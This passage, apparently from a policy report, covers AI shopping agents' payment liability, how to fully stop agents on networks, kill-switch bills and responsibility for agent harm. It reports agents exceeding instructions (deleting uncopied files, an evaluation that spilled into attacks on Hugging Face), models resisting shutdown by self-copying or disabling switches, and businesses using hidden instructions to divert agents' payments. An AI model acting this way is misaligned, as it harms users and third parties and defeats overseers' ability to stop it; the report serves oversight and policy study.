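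Mastercard has released an open specification, *Verifiable Intent*, that links the credential provider, the customer and the agent in a chain of signatures, with limits such as an amount range, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. That document describes liability in disputes over agents' purchases as ambiguous. Mastercard's public rules for processing payments did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them.

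A signed limit helps prove that an agent exceeded it, but someone still has to bear the loss. According to TinyFish's newsletter *The chargeback form has no box for this*, Visa's rules hold the cardholder responsible as if she had made the purchase herself, though this is a second-hand account, so it may not be reliable. Visa has told banks that payments without a person present need new liability frameworks.

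American Express has promised more and plans to cover errors that neither the merchant nor the cardholder made. Its head of global innovation, Luke Gebb, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) in April that nobody had worked out how to deal with such errors. In October the company published a framework under which the cardholder approves her instructions before the agent receives a payment credential, though no live service used it yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

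The cover described in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* applies only to US cards and registered agents, and only if American Express has received the approved instructions. The customer must first try to return the purchase. Claims may fail if the instructions used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". A price limit such as "under £1,500" would probably be specific enough.

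A bank can also refuse agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that use its customers' card details, while agents already pay with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Executives at other large banks doubt they could reliably spot agents.

### Wallets on a blockchain

An agent can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The owner can limit the agent's spending without a bank, for example by putting only $50 in its wallet or by programming the wallet to refuse any payment above $5.

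With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website requests payment and the agent replies with a signed stablecoin transfer. The payment settles immediately, with no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens or reverse a transfer, but most do so only at the request of a court or public authority, as FBT Gibbons notes. An owner who wants to refuse a payment must do so before the agent makes it.

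| Scheme | Who can refuse | Until when | Who bears an agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Shopper, credential provider, merchant or processor | The processor takes the money | Depends on the payment method |
| Visa and Mastercard | Shopper, card issuer or merchant | The issuer approves the payment, though it may reverse it later | Unsettled, but often the shopper if the agent kept to her limits |
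| American Express's planned cover | Shopper, American Express or merchant | American Express approves the payment, though it may reverse it later | American Express, if the agent departed from instructions it can verify |
| Stablecoin wallet using x402 | Owner, or the wallet's preset limit | The wallet sends the payment | The owner, unless the merchant agrees to a refund |

### What the law says about mistakes

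Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets a person undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated agent. Suppose a traveller types 11 rooms instead of 1 into a hotel's booking program, which gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can undo the booking if she tells the hotel promptly, takes reasonable steps to return anything she received, and has not benefited from it. The hotel cannot remove this right in its terms.

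The section covers an error made by the individual, so it probably doesn't cover one made by a shopper's own agent. A merchant can also satisfy the rule by adding a confirmation page, but an agent may click through that page without the shopper seeing it, so she has no real chance to correct an error.

Consumer payment rules mostly ask whether the customer authorised the payment:

| Rules | When a payment is unauthorised | What the customer gets |
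|---|---|---|
| US debit cards and bank transfers (Regulation E) | Someone without actual authority made it, and the customer did not benefit | Her loss is usually capped at $50 if she reports it promptly |
| US credit cards (Regulation Z) | The user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder did not benefit | Her loss is capped at $50 |
| EU and UK payment services law | The payer did not consent to the payment or to a series that includes it | Normally a refund by the end of the next business day, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

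FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under Regulation E, the payment may well count as authorised because the customer gave the agent access to her account. She can withdraw that authority by telling her bank, but this protects her only against later payments.

In the EU and the UK, a customer who signs a mandate for her agent to book a holiday under £1,500 seems to consent to any holiday payment within that limit, but not to a total of £1,700. If the agent only has her card number, the bank may argue that she consented to the larger amount too. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, so a signed limit would help her. A separate rule allows refunds of some payments that a merchant initiates, if the customer had not agreed an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. That rule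 doesn't help if the agent books a destination she didn't expect at a reasonable price.

Credit cards offer further protection, but mainly against merchants' failures. For purchases costing between £100 and £30,000, Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes the card issuer share liability if the merchant breaks the contract or misrepresents what it sells. The consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether this protection applies to purchases through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World. Even if it does, an airline that provides the flight the agent ordered has not broken its contract.

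### Authorised in general but unwanted in particular

TinyFish describes an example that lawyers at the firm Goodwin use. An agent books a traveller a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. But she has one hour between flights to clear customs and check her bags in again, and she would have refused the booking if she had seen it first.

If an agent buys a flight that conflicts with a preference the shopper never stated, the payment probably still counts as authorised. That seems right for the airline and the bank, because neither could have known about the preference. If an unstated preference were enough to cancel a payment, any shopper who changed her mind could blame her agent.

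That does not mean the shopper should bear the loss. The agent's provider decides how the agent interprets instructions, and it can spread the cost of errors over many customers. At a panel in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. Her principle clearly covers the £1,700 holiday but not the short connection, where the agent stayed within its instructions.

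A duty of care might cover both. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, made Meta promise to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. Booking an impossible connection could break that promise, though Meta's terms also warn that Muse may be inaccurate.

The shopper could insist on approving the finished booking but might still miss the short connection, as people in the experiments on approval missed many errors. Media Drum World also warns that people who approve a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs. Her approval is more useful if the screen shows "one hour to clear customs and check in your bags again" rather than only the flight times.

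The UK Treasury asked in Question 15 of its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation does not propose who should pay for an agent's mistake. It closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026), and the government said it would then set out how it would implement the reforms.

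The Treasury has committed to removing the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. The law firm Pinsent Masons says in *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* that the existing rules suit payments that people make themselves, but not agents that make many payments for them.

### How well do agents choose?

An agent can keep to every limit and still make a poor choice. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well agents serve their users. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, plus one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and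 paid.

The researchers scored each purchase by a simple formula:

> benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who paid $9 for a meal worth $20 to her gained $11, but if she required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost $9.

When the market showed agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible outcome. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

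Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Taking the first of several equal offers doesn't harm the customer, but the habit means businesses can win sales by answering quickly instead of offering a better price. AP2's checks would not detect this, since the first holiday under £1,500 satisfies the mandate even if a better one arrives a second later. A marketplace could hold all the offers for a few seconds and show them to the agent together, though the researchers did not test this.

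Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, while hidden instructions often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. Qwen3-14B, a weak model, sometimes bought far too much, which a spending limit could have prevented.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better. The customers and businesses were artificial, and no agent could learn from earlier purchases. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can fail their users while following the rules than it is of how often this happens now.

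### The price of a refund

If a payment can be reversed, the merchant bears the risk that it will be. Suppose a travel company sells the £1,450 holiday, pays £1,377.50 to the airline and the hotel, and keeps £72.50. If the customer wins a chargeback and the company cannot recover what it paid, it loses the profit from 19 other bookings:

> £1,377.50 ÷ £72.50 = 19

The company loses money if customers reverse more than one booking in 20. It would have to raise its prices or turn agents away well before reversals reached that rate. Some customers might also falsely blame their agents to get their money back. American Express reduces this risk by asking for verified instructions and for the customer to have attempted a return, but those conditions also exclude some honest claims.

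Irreversible payments shift risk from the merchant to the buyer. A website that sells an article for two cents can deliver it immediately to an unknown agent, but a thief who tricks the agent can also keep the money. For small purchases, the owner can limit losses by keeping little money in the agent's wallet. That does not work for a holiday, because the wallet has to hold enough to pay for it.

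UK payment firms can hold some payments for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect that a fraudster tricked the customer into paying and need time to contact her. One compromise would be to hold every payment an agent makes for that long. Shoppers would have time to spot bad bookings, but the fare might rise or the room might go to someone else.

The shopper can also pay extra for a refundable booking. If it costs £1,450 and a non-refundable one costs £1,300, the refundable one is cheaper on average if there is more than about a 10% chance that she will need to cancel:

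> £1,450 × (1 − 0.103) ≈ £1,300

She can tell the agent to book only refundable travel. If the mandate includes that condition, the airline's and the hotel's software can check it before accepting the order.

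## How can agents be stopped across computer networks?

A shopper who changes her mind can refuse the payment. On a company's network, ending the agent's program may change very little, because most of the agent's work takes place on other machines. Suppose an engineer has told an agent to move a customer database to new servers and delete the old files. She sees it deleting files that it hasn't copied yet and ends the program. The deletions may continue for several reasons:

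- **Instructions already sent.** The agent has asked a storage system to delete 40,000 files, and that system works through the list whether or not the agent is still running.
- **Ordinary programs.** The agent wrote a small script that deletes old files every hour, and another machine's scheduler keeps starting it.
- **Copies and sub-agents.** The agent gave parts of the job to three sub-agents, which run separately. The company's servers may also restart the agent, since many companies set them up to restart any program that stops.
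- **Valid credentials.** The sub-agents and the script still hold keys that other systems accept.

### The order of a full stop

A full stop takes six steps:

1. **Halt new actions.** End the agent and its known sub-agents, and switch off whatever restarts them.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel every key that the agent held or passed on, including any it could use to obtain new ones.
3. **Cut network access.** Disconnect the machines it ran on from everything except the investigators' tools.
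4. **Cancel pending work.** Empty the queues and remove the scheduled jobs.
5. **Check effects.** Find out what the agent changed, using records from the systems it reached and not the agent's own logs.
6. **Restore service.** Repair the damage from backups and issue new credentials. A named person then decides whether the agent may run again.

The engineer halts the agent first because halting is quick, but this stops only the copies she knows about. Revoking the agent's keys also works on copies she doesn't know about, because other systems will reject those keys. If a copy has found a different key, cutting network access helps, but only on machines the company controls. None of these steps removes the hourly script if it runs under the scheduler's own account, so pending work needs a separate step.

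The first three steps should follow automatically from one decision, much as a trading firm's kill function must be able to cancel all of the firm's orders. The engineer has little time to look up every key while files are disappearing. The last three steps need more thought and may take days. It is better to disconnect a machine than to switch it off, which erases evidence in its memory.

### Nine thousand more calls

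Suppose the agent's credential is a token that expires after 15 minutes, and a sub-agent uses it 10 times a second. If the engineer ends the main program just after the agent received the token, but does not revoke it, the sub-agent can still make

> 15 minutes × 60 seconds × 10 calls = 9,000 calls

If she stops the program at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half that, which is still a lot of calls if each one deletes a file.

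Revoking the token may not help immediately. Many systems check a token's digital signature and expiry date themselves, without contacting whoever issued it. This is fast, but the system won't learn about a revocation until the token expires. Other arrangements shorten the gap at some cost:

| Arrangement | Most calls after revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, no contact with the issuer | 9,000 | Slow revocation |
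| 1-minute token, no contact with the issuer | 600 | 15 times as many renewals |
| 15-minute token, with revocation notices that arrive in 2 seconds | 20 | Every system must receive and apply the notices |
| Check with the issuer at every call | Only calls already under way | A delay on each call, and no work if the issuer is offline |

Checking every call is probably worth the delay for an agent that can delete data or move money. The first arrangement is enough for an agent that only reads public web pages.

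An agent can keep its access after a short-lived token expires, though. Programs commonly receive a second, longer-lived credential that they exchange for fresh tokens. If the engineer forgets to revoke that credential, the agent can keep renewing its access beyond the first 15 minutes. Sub-agents can also extend access. An agent whose token expires at 10:15 might give a sub-agent a new 15-minute token at 10:14, which would last until 10:29. The issuer can prevent this by refusing to issue any token that would expire later than the one it came from.

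### Whose agent is it?

An engineer can revoke an agent's credentials only if she knows which ones it has. If she let the agent use her own login, revoking that login locks her out as well. The logs also record everything the agent did under her name. An agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person or company it acts for.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring in *Visibility into AI Agents*. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent and, ideally, who deployed it. An activity log records what the agent did and with whom. The proposal did not settle how a website should check an identifier, and an agent could copy one that belongs to another agent.

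Researchers addressed this in 2025 by adapting the standards that already let people give one app limited access to another. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues proposed a delegated credential, a signed token that identifies the user, the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains some of these standards, concluded that they work reasonably well for agents inside one company but less well when agents cross between companies or create sub-agents, which are also the cases where access is hardest to revoke. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on how to apply identity standards to agents.

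For the database job, a useful credential would name the engineer, the agent and any parent agent, list the servers the agent may change, and give an expiry time. If every log entry included the same details, one search would find all the sub-agents and everything they touched.

Identifiers are most useful for companies that want to be identifiable. An attacker will not register an agent under his own name, so a network still has to be able to block agents it can't identify.

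### Signs in May, understanding in July

OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand it until after agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

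OpenAI, which ran the agents, contained the attack nine days after it began, so a stop button that worked a minute faster would have made no real difference. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no authority over them elsewhere. OpenAI had that authority but did not know it needed to use it. A traceable identifier might have shown sooner whose agents they were, although an agent that breaks its limits can't be relied on to identify itself honestly. A quick way to ask other companies whether the agents were theirs would probably have helped too.

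### When waiting for a person is the danger

In cyber defence, requiring a person to approve each action may let an intruder succeed. Security firms measure breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike, which sells security software and so has an interest in alarming figures, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds. An analyst who responds to alerts within 20 minutes can interrupt the average intrusion but not the fastest.

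Whether to act without her depends on what a mistake would cost. If waiting for her would cause extra damage D when the alarm is real, and acting on a false alarm would cost C, then acting at once is better on average when

> probability that the alarm is real > C ÷ (C + D)

If disconnecting one laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and leaving an intruder on it for 20 minutes adds $50,000 of damage, software should disconnect it whenever the probability of an intruder is above 0.4%. For a server that handles customers' payments, a mistaken disconnection might cost $100,000 and the delay might add $150,000, which raises the threshold to 40%. In doubtful cases, it is then worth waiting for an analyst who can quickly improve on the software's guess.

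Companies commonly let software quarantine a suspicious file, block an internet address, disconnect a single computer or disable a single account. Most of these automated actions are small and easy to undo, so a person can review them afterwards. Companies tend to require human approval for shutting down central servers, deleting data and making changes that affect the whole company. Microsoft's security software, for example, can remove a threat from an ordinary folder automatically but ask for approval in folders that contain the operating system. However, an intruder who knows what triggers the automated defences can use false alarms to lock staff out of their own accounts.

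Mobile networks divide work between software and people in a similar way. When a mast fails, software can raise the power of its neighbours to cover the gap, and when someone cuts a cable, it can reroute traffic. It also moves phones between crowded and empty masts all day, too often for anyone to approve each move. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). Many large operators have aimed for level 4, which still leaves some situations to people. Operators are generally more cautious about changes to the core routers that carry everyone's traffic.

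An outage at the Canadian operator Rogers in July 2022 shows how a network failure can make it hard for engineers to reach the equipment they need to fix. Staff removed a filter from a router's settings, and a flood of routing data crashed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. According to a review by Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator, Rogers had rated the overall upgrade as high risk, but a risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating for this step because earlier steps had gone well. Engineers then struggled to reach the routers because their management network depended on the core that had failed. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

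No AI agent was involved, but an engineer trying to stop one could face the same problem. A stop command may never arrive if it travels over the network the agent has disrupted. The engineer needs a separate connection, and her staff need phones that work without the company's own service.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Fast automatic defence can cause an outage if it acts everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its security software an update meant to help them recognise new attacks. The update was faulty, but a bug in an automated check had let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had crashed 8.5 million computers. The crashes led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

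Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those could not start properly, so they could not download a correction, and staff had to fix them one at a time. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software were not protected, because that setting did not apply to this kind of update.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and needed the same 78 minutes to notice the fault, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive them. Staging leaves the other 99% exposed to a new attack while they wait, but an hour's delay does little harm when the update is routine. If an attack is already spreading, a company may reasonably accept more risk, but it should still avoid sending an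 untested change to its most important machines first.

### Who could order a shutdown in the United States?

After the July incident, US politicians proposed several laws on stopping AI systems. None had passed by late November 2026.

| Proposal | Who must be able to stop what | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers, their own models | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | In a House committee |
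| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers, the advanced models they sell | The developer | A senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations, agents on their own networks | The organisation | Introduced in the House in September |
| California's recommendations | Large developers, their own models | The developer, or the state in an emergency | The governor's office has drafted a bill |

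The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, is the most detailed of these. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off particular users, and shut the model down completely.

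The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include conduct that has not yet caused harm, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and notify users where possible. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

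Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the July incident might not have triggered these powers, because it began in an evaluation and the bill excludes structured testing. A lawyer could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached another company's servers. The drafters could settle this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test. The bill also applies to technology that a company offers to outsiders, but one of the models in the incident was still in internal testing.

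A bill that the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists as in committee would give companies 15 days to report an incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so officials relying on such a report could learn of a similar attack long after it ended.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill without a normal vote, which any one senator can prevent. Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The bill would help if a company lacked the means to stop its model, but not if the company preferred to keep it running.

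The **Stop Rogue AI Act** comes closest to addressing the problem of the engineer and her database, because it concerns the organisations where agents run. According to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), NIST would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and use. The standards would be guidance for everyone else. Several of the bill's supporters, such as Palo Alto Networks, sell network security and could profit from it, but they also know how hard it is to find unregistered agents.

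California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend new laws, including a possible kill switch. The order did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

The agencies' recommendations, published in November, would let the state halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The House bill, by contrast, would require a covered incident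 to have already occurred.

Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

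Another bill in Congress, by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, may pass before these do. Semafor describes it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz says it will address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, so it may do little about agents on ordinary networks.

### Would a kill switch work?

One objection to a kill switch is that a distributed system has no single place to switch it off. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, advanced models can resist shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and people have already caught models trying all three.

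The objection is weaker for agents whose model runs only on the developer's servers. Such an agent has to send a request to those servers each time it chooses its next step, so the developer can stop thousands of agents at once by refusing the requests. Any ordinary programs the agents have started will keep running, and the agents' owners will still have to revoke credentials and cancel pending work. The objection is much stronger for models that anyone can download, because no order to the developer can stop a copy on someone else's computer. The people who run the systems that the copy tries to reach can still block it, which is a reason to give them tools like those in the Stop Rogue AI Act as well.

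Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and do no more. He is probably right about speed, because officials will usually know less than the company and learn it later. An order would be more useful when a company knows about the danger and refuses to act, perhaps because it would lose customers in a shutdown. California's proposal also covers a developer that cannot contain its model, but ordering that developer to do so would achieve little, so the order would need to apply to the data centres where the model runs.

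Thierer's second warning applies mainly to rules that companies can satisfy with paperwork alone. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing shutdowns without notice and publishing how long each one took.

Paul objected that doctors might have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt a small medical software company from that duty, but its software would still fail if it ran on a model that the government had ordered offline. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses in general. A shutdown could also disable security agents that were defending other companies against faulty agents.

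The House bill would partly address this problem by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Disabling the model's ability to run commands, for instance, might stop a faulty agent while leaving the prescription software working. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and a different supplier's model may respond differently to the same instructions. A hospital could discover these differences before an emergency by switching to its backup for an afternoon every few months, with staff ready to check prescriptions by hand.

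## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Suppose the engineer has stopped her agent and restored what she could from backups, but some customers' records are permanently lost. The customers want compensation, and the company wants to know whose mistake it was. The agent deleted files before copying them, which the engineer never told it to do. The model's developer had never heard of the database, and nobody can usefully punish the agent.

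### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Applied to the deleted records, it runs like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and could have prevented it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete the files first, because it chose its own steps.
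3. The agent is not responsible either, because it cannot understand blame or suffer a punishment.
4. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for the loss.

The usual reply is that the second premise is too strict. The engineer did not foresee this particular deletion, but she chose to let an unpredictable agent delete files, and she could foresee that it might delete the wrong ones.

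Courts generally ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a case Blycha and colleagues cite, workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was badly burned in the explosion that followed. He won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Published incidents already show AI agents exceeding their instructions and doing things nobody can undo. Blycha and colleagues therefore treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the risk that its deployer should have foreseen.

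This narrows the gap but probably does not close it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the law does not hold people responsible for everything their human agents or machines do. Responsibility depends on what those people could foresee and which precautions they took. The paper also cites the legal scholar Selbst, who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless someone can explain how the system works. If the engineer had tested the agent, kept backups and restricted its permissions, and it still caused a kind of harm that nobody had seen before, it is hard to say what she did wrong. Someone still has to bear the loss, but who should pay is a separate question from who is to blame.

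### Knowledge, control and the nearest person

Reed and colleagues also cite a condition from Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. With AI agents, one party often has the knowledge and another has the control. For example, the developer may know that its model sometimes skips checks but not that a company has given it access to a customer database, while the company doesn't know about the skipped checks. The developer may keep a weakness secret for commercial reasons or be unaware of it. Other faults appear only when the model runs with the company's own software.

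Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties that match how much they contribute to the risk, what they know and how well they can prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, but as a large AI supplier it would presumably prefer the opposite conclusion.

A firm can also use Fraser and Suzor's condition as a checklist before it starts an agent. If the person who would take the blame lacks the information or authority to prevent the harm, the firm can provide what is missing.

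When an agent causes harm, the blame may fall on the person who was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had led the operators to believe that an open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

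The case of the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash is less clear. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on one person to stay alert for hours.

A trading firm could create a moral crumple zone by having a junior trader approve all 200 of the selling agent's orders. If the 140th order is a mistake, he is on record as having approved it, even if he had two seconds to read it and no permission to stop the agent.

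### Five ways to assign responsibility

| Arrangement | What it encourages before the harm | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named senior manager | Asking questions, keeping records and refusing weak plans | A fine does not compensate victims, and the manager may become too cautious |
| Fault liability | Taking the precautions that a court would expect | Victims have to prove carelessness, often from the firm's own records |
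| Strict liability for the deployer | Taking worthwhile precautions and running fewer risky agents | A firm without money cannot pay, and it may be paying for the developer's fault |
| Liability shared with the developer | Fixing faults that affect many deployers | Each may rely on the other, or shift the cost by contract |
| Insurance | Meeting the insurer's conditions | An insured firm has less reason to be careful, and one fault can cause many claims |

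Under fault liability, a company pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays for the damage however careful it was. Suppose an agent has a 6% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage to other people, and an extra check that costs $40,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1%:

> damage the check prevents: (6% − 1%) × $1 million = $50,000 a year
>
> damage that remains: 1% × $1 million = $10,000 a year

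The company should buy the check under either rule. A court would probably find it careless to save $40,000 by letting others suffer $50,000 of damage, and under strict liability the company would have to pay for that damage.

The two rules differ on who bears the remaining $10,000 of damage a year. Suppose the agent earns the company $8,000 a year after the cost of the check. Under fault liability, the company runs the agent because the victims bear the remaining damage. Under strict liability, the company would lose $2,000 a year, so it doesn't run the agent. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents in general in 1980. The point counts in favour of strict liability for agents whose risk nobody can fully remove.

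Neither rule has much effect on a company that cannot pay the damages. If the company owns only $200,000, even escaping all liability would save it 6% × $200,000 = $12,000 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to spend $40,000 on the check. Blycha and colleagues have the opposite worry, that strict liability would deter firms from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

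Fault liability is also hard to use when a victim cannot see how the agent reached its decision. The European Commission proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

Sharing liability with the developer makes most sense when only the developer can fix the flaw. If a flaw costs each of 50,000 companies $100 a year and fixing it costs $1 million, no single company would pay for the fix, although together they lose $5 million a year. A revised EU directive makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for defective software put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property or lost personal data, so a fund that loses money through a defective trading agent would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

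An insurer can act as an outside inspector, for example by charging less if a firm regularly tests its kill function. But AI agents are hard to insure because their failures may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling $10 million. If all the losses would come from one fault in a model they share, the insurer faces no claims in most years and $1 billion in claims about once a century. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some deployers may have less cover than they think.

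It might be sensible for the deployer to compensate victims without proof of fault, recover money from the developer if the model was defective, and insure against losses it could not afford. But this arrangement doesn't identify a person who should have stopped the agent, and the company may come to see payment as a cost of doing business. A named manager responsible for stopping the agent matters more for human control.

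### The UK Senior Managers regime

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators found it hard to hold individual executives responsible for what their banks had done. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. The regulator must approve people before they take certain senior jobs, and each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities.

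The regulator can sanction a senior manager under this duty if it proves three things:

- The firm broke a rule.
- She was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect. Firms must also certify every year that certain less senior staff, including those who approve the launch of trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs. By contrast, the certificate that a US broker's chief executive signs covers controls.

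The best test of the regime so far was a computer failure that didn't involve AI. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by SABIS, a company in the same banking group. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank did not get back to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling.

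The PRA fined Abarca because it found that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier, SABIS, not just because the move went wrong. TSB had not properly reassessed whether SABIS could do the work, and Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. He was not a moral crumple zone, since he had the seniority to demand better evidence and to object if he did not get it.

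The case also shows the regime's limits. The fine came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of what the bank paid. Neither regulator fined SABIS. Still, the case is relevant to other managers, because Abarca was fined over his reliance on a supplier, and most firms in the UK survey rely mainly on their AI supplier's assurances.

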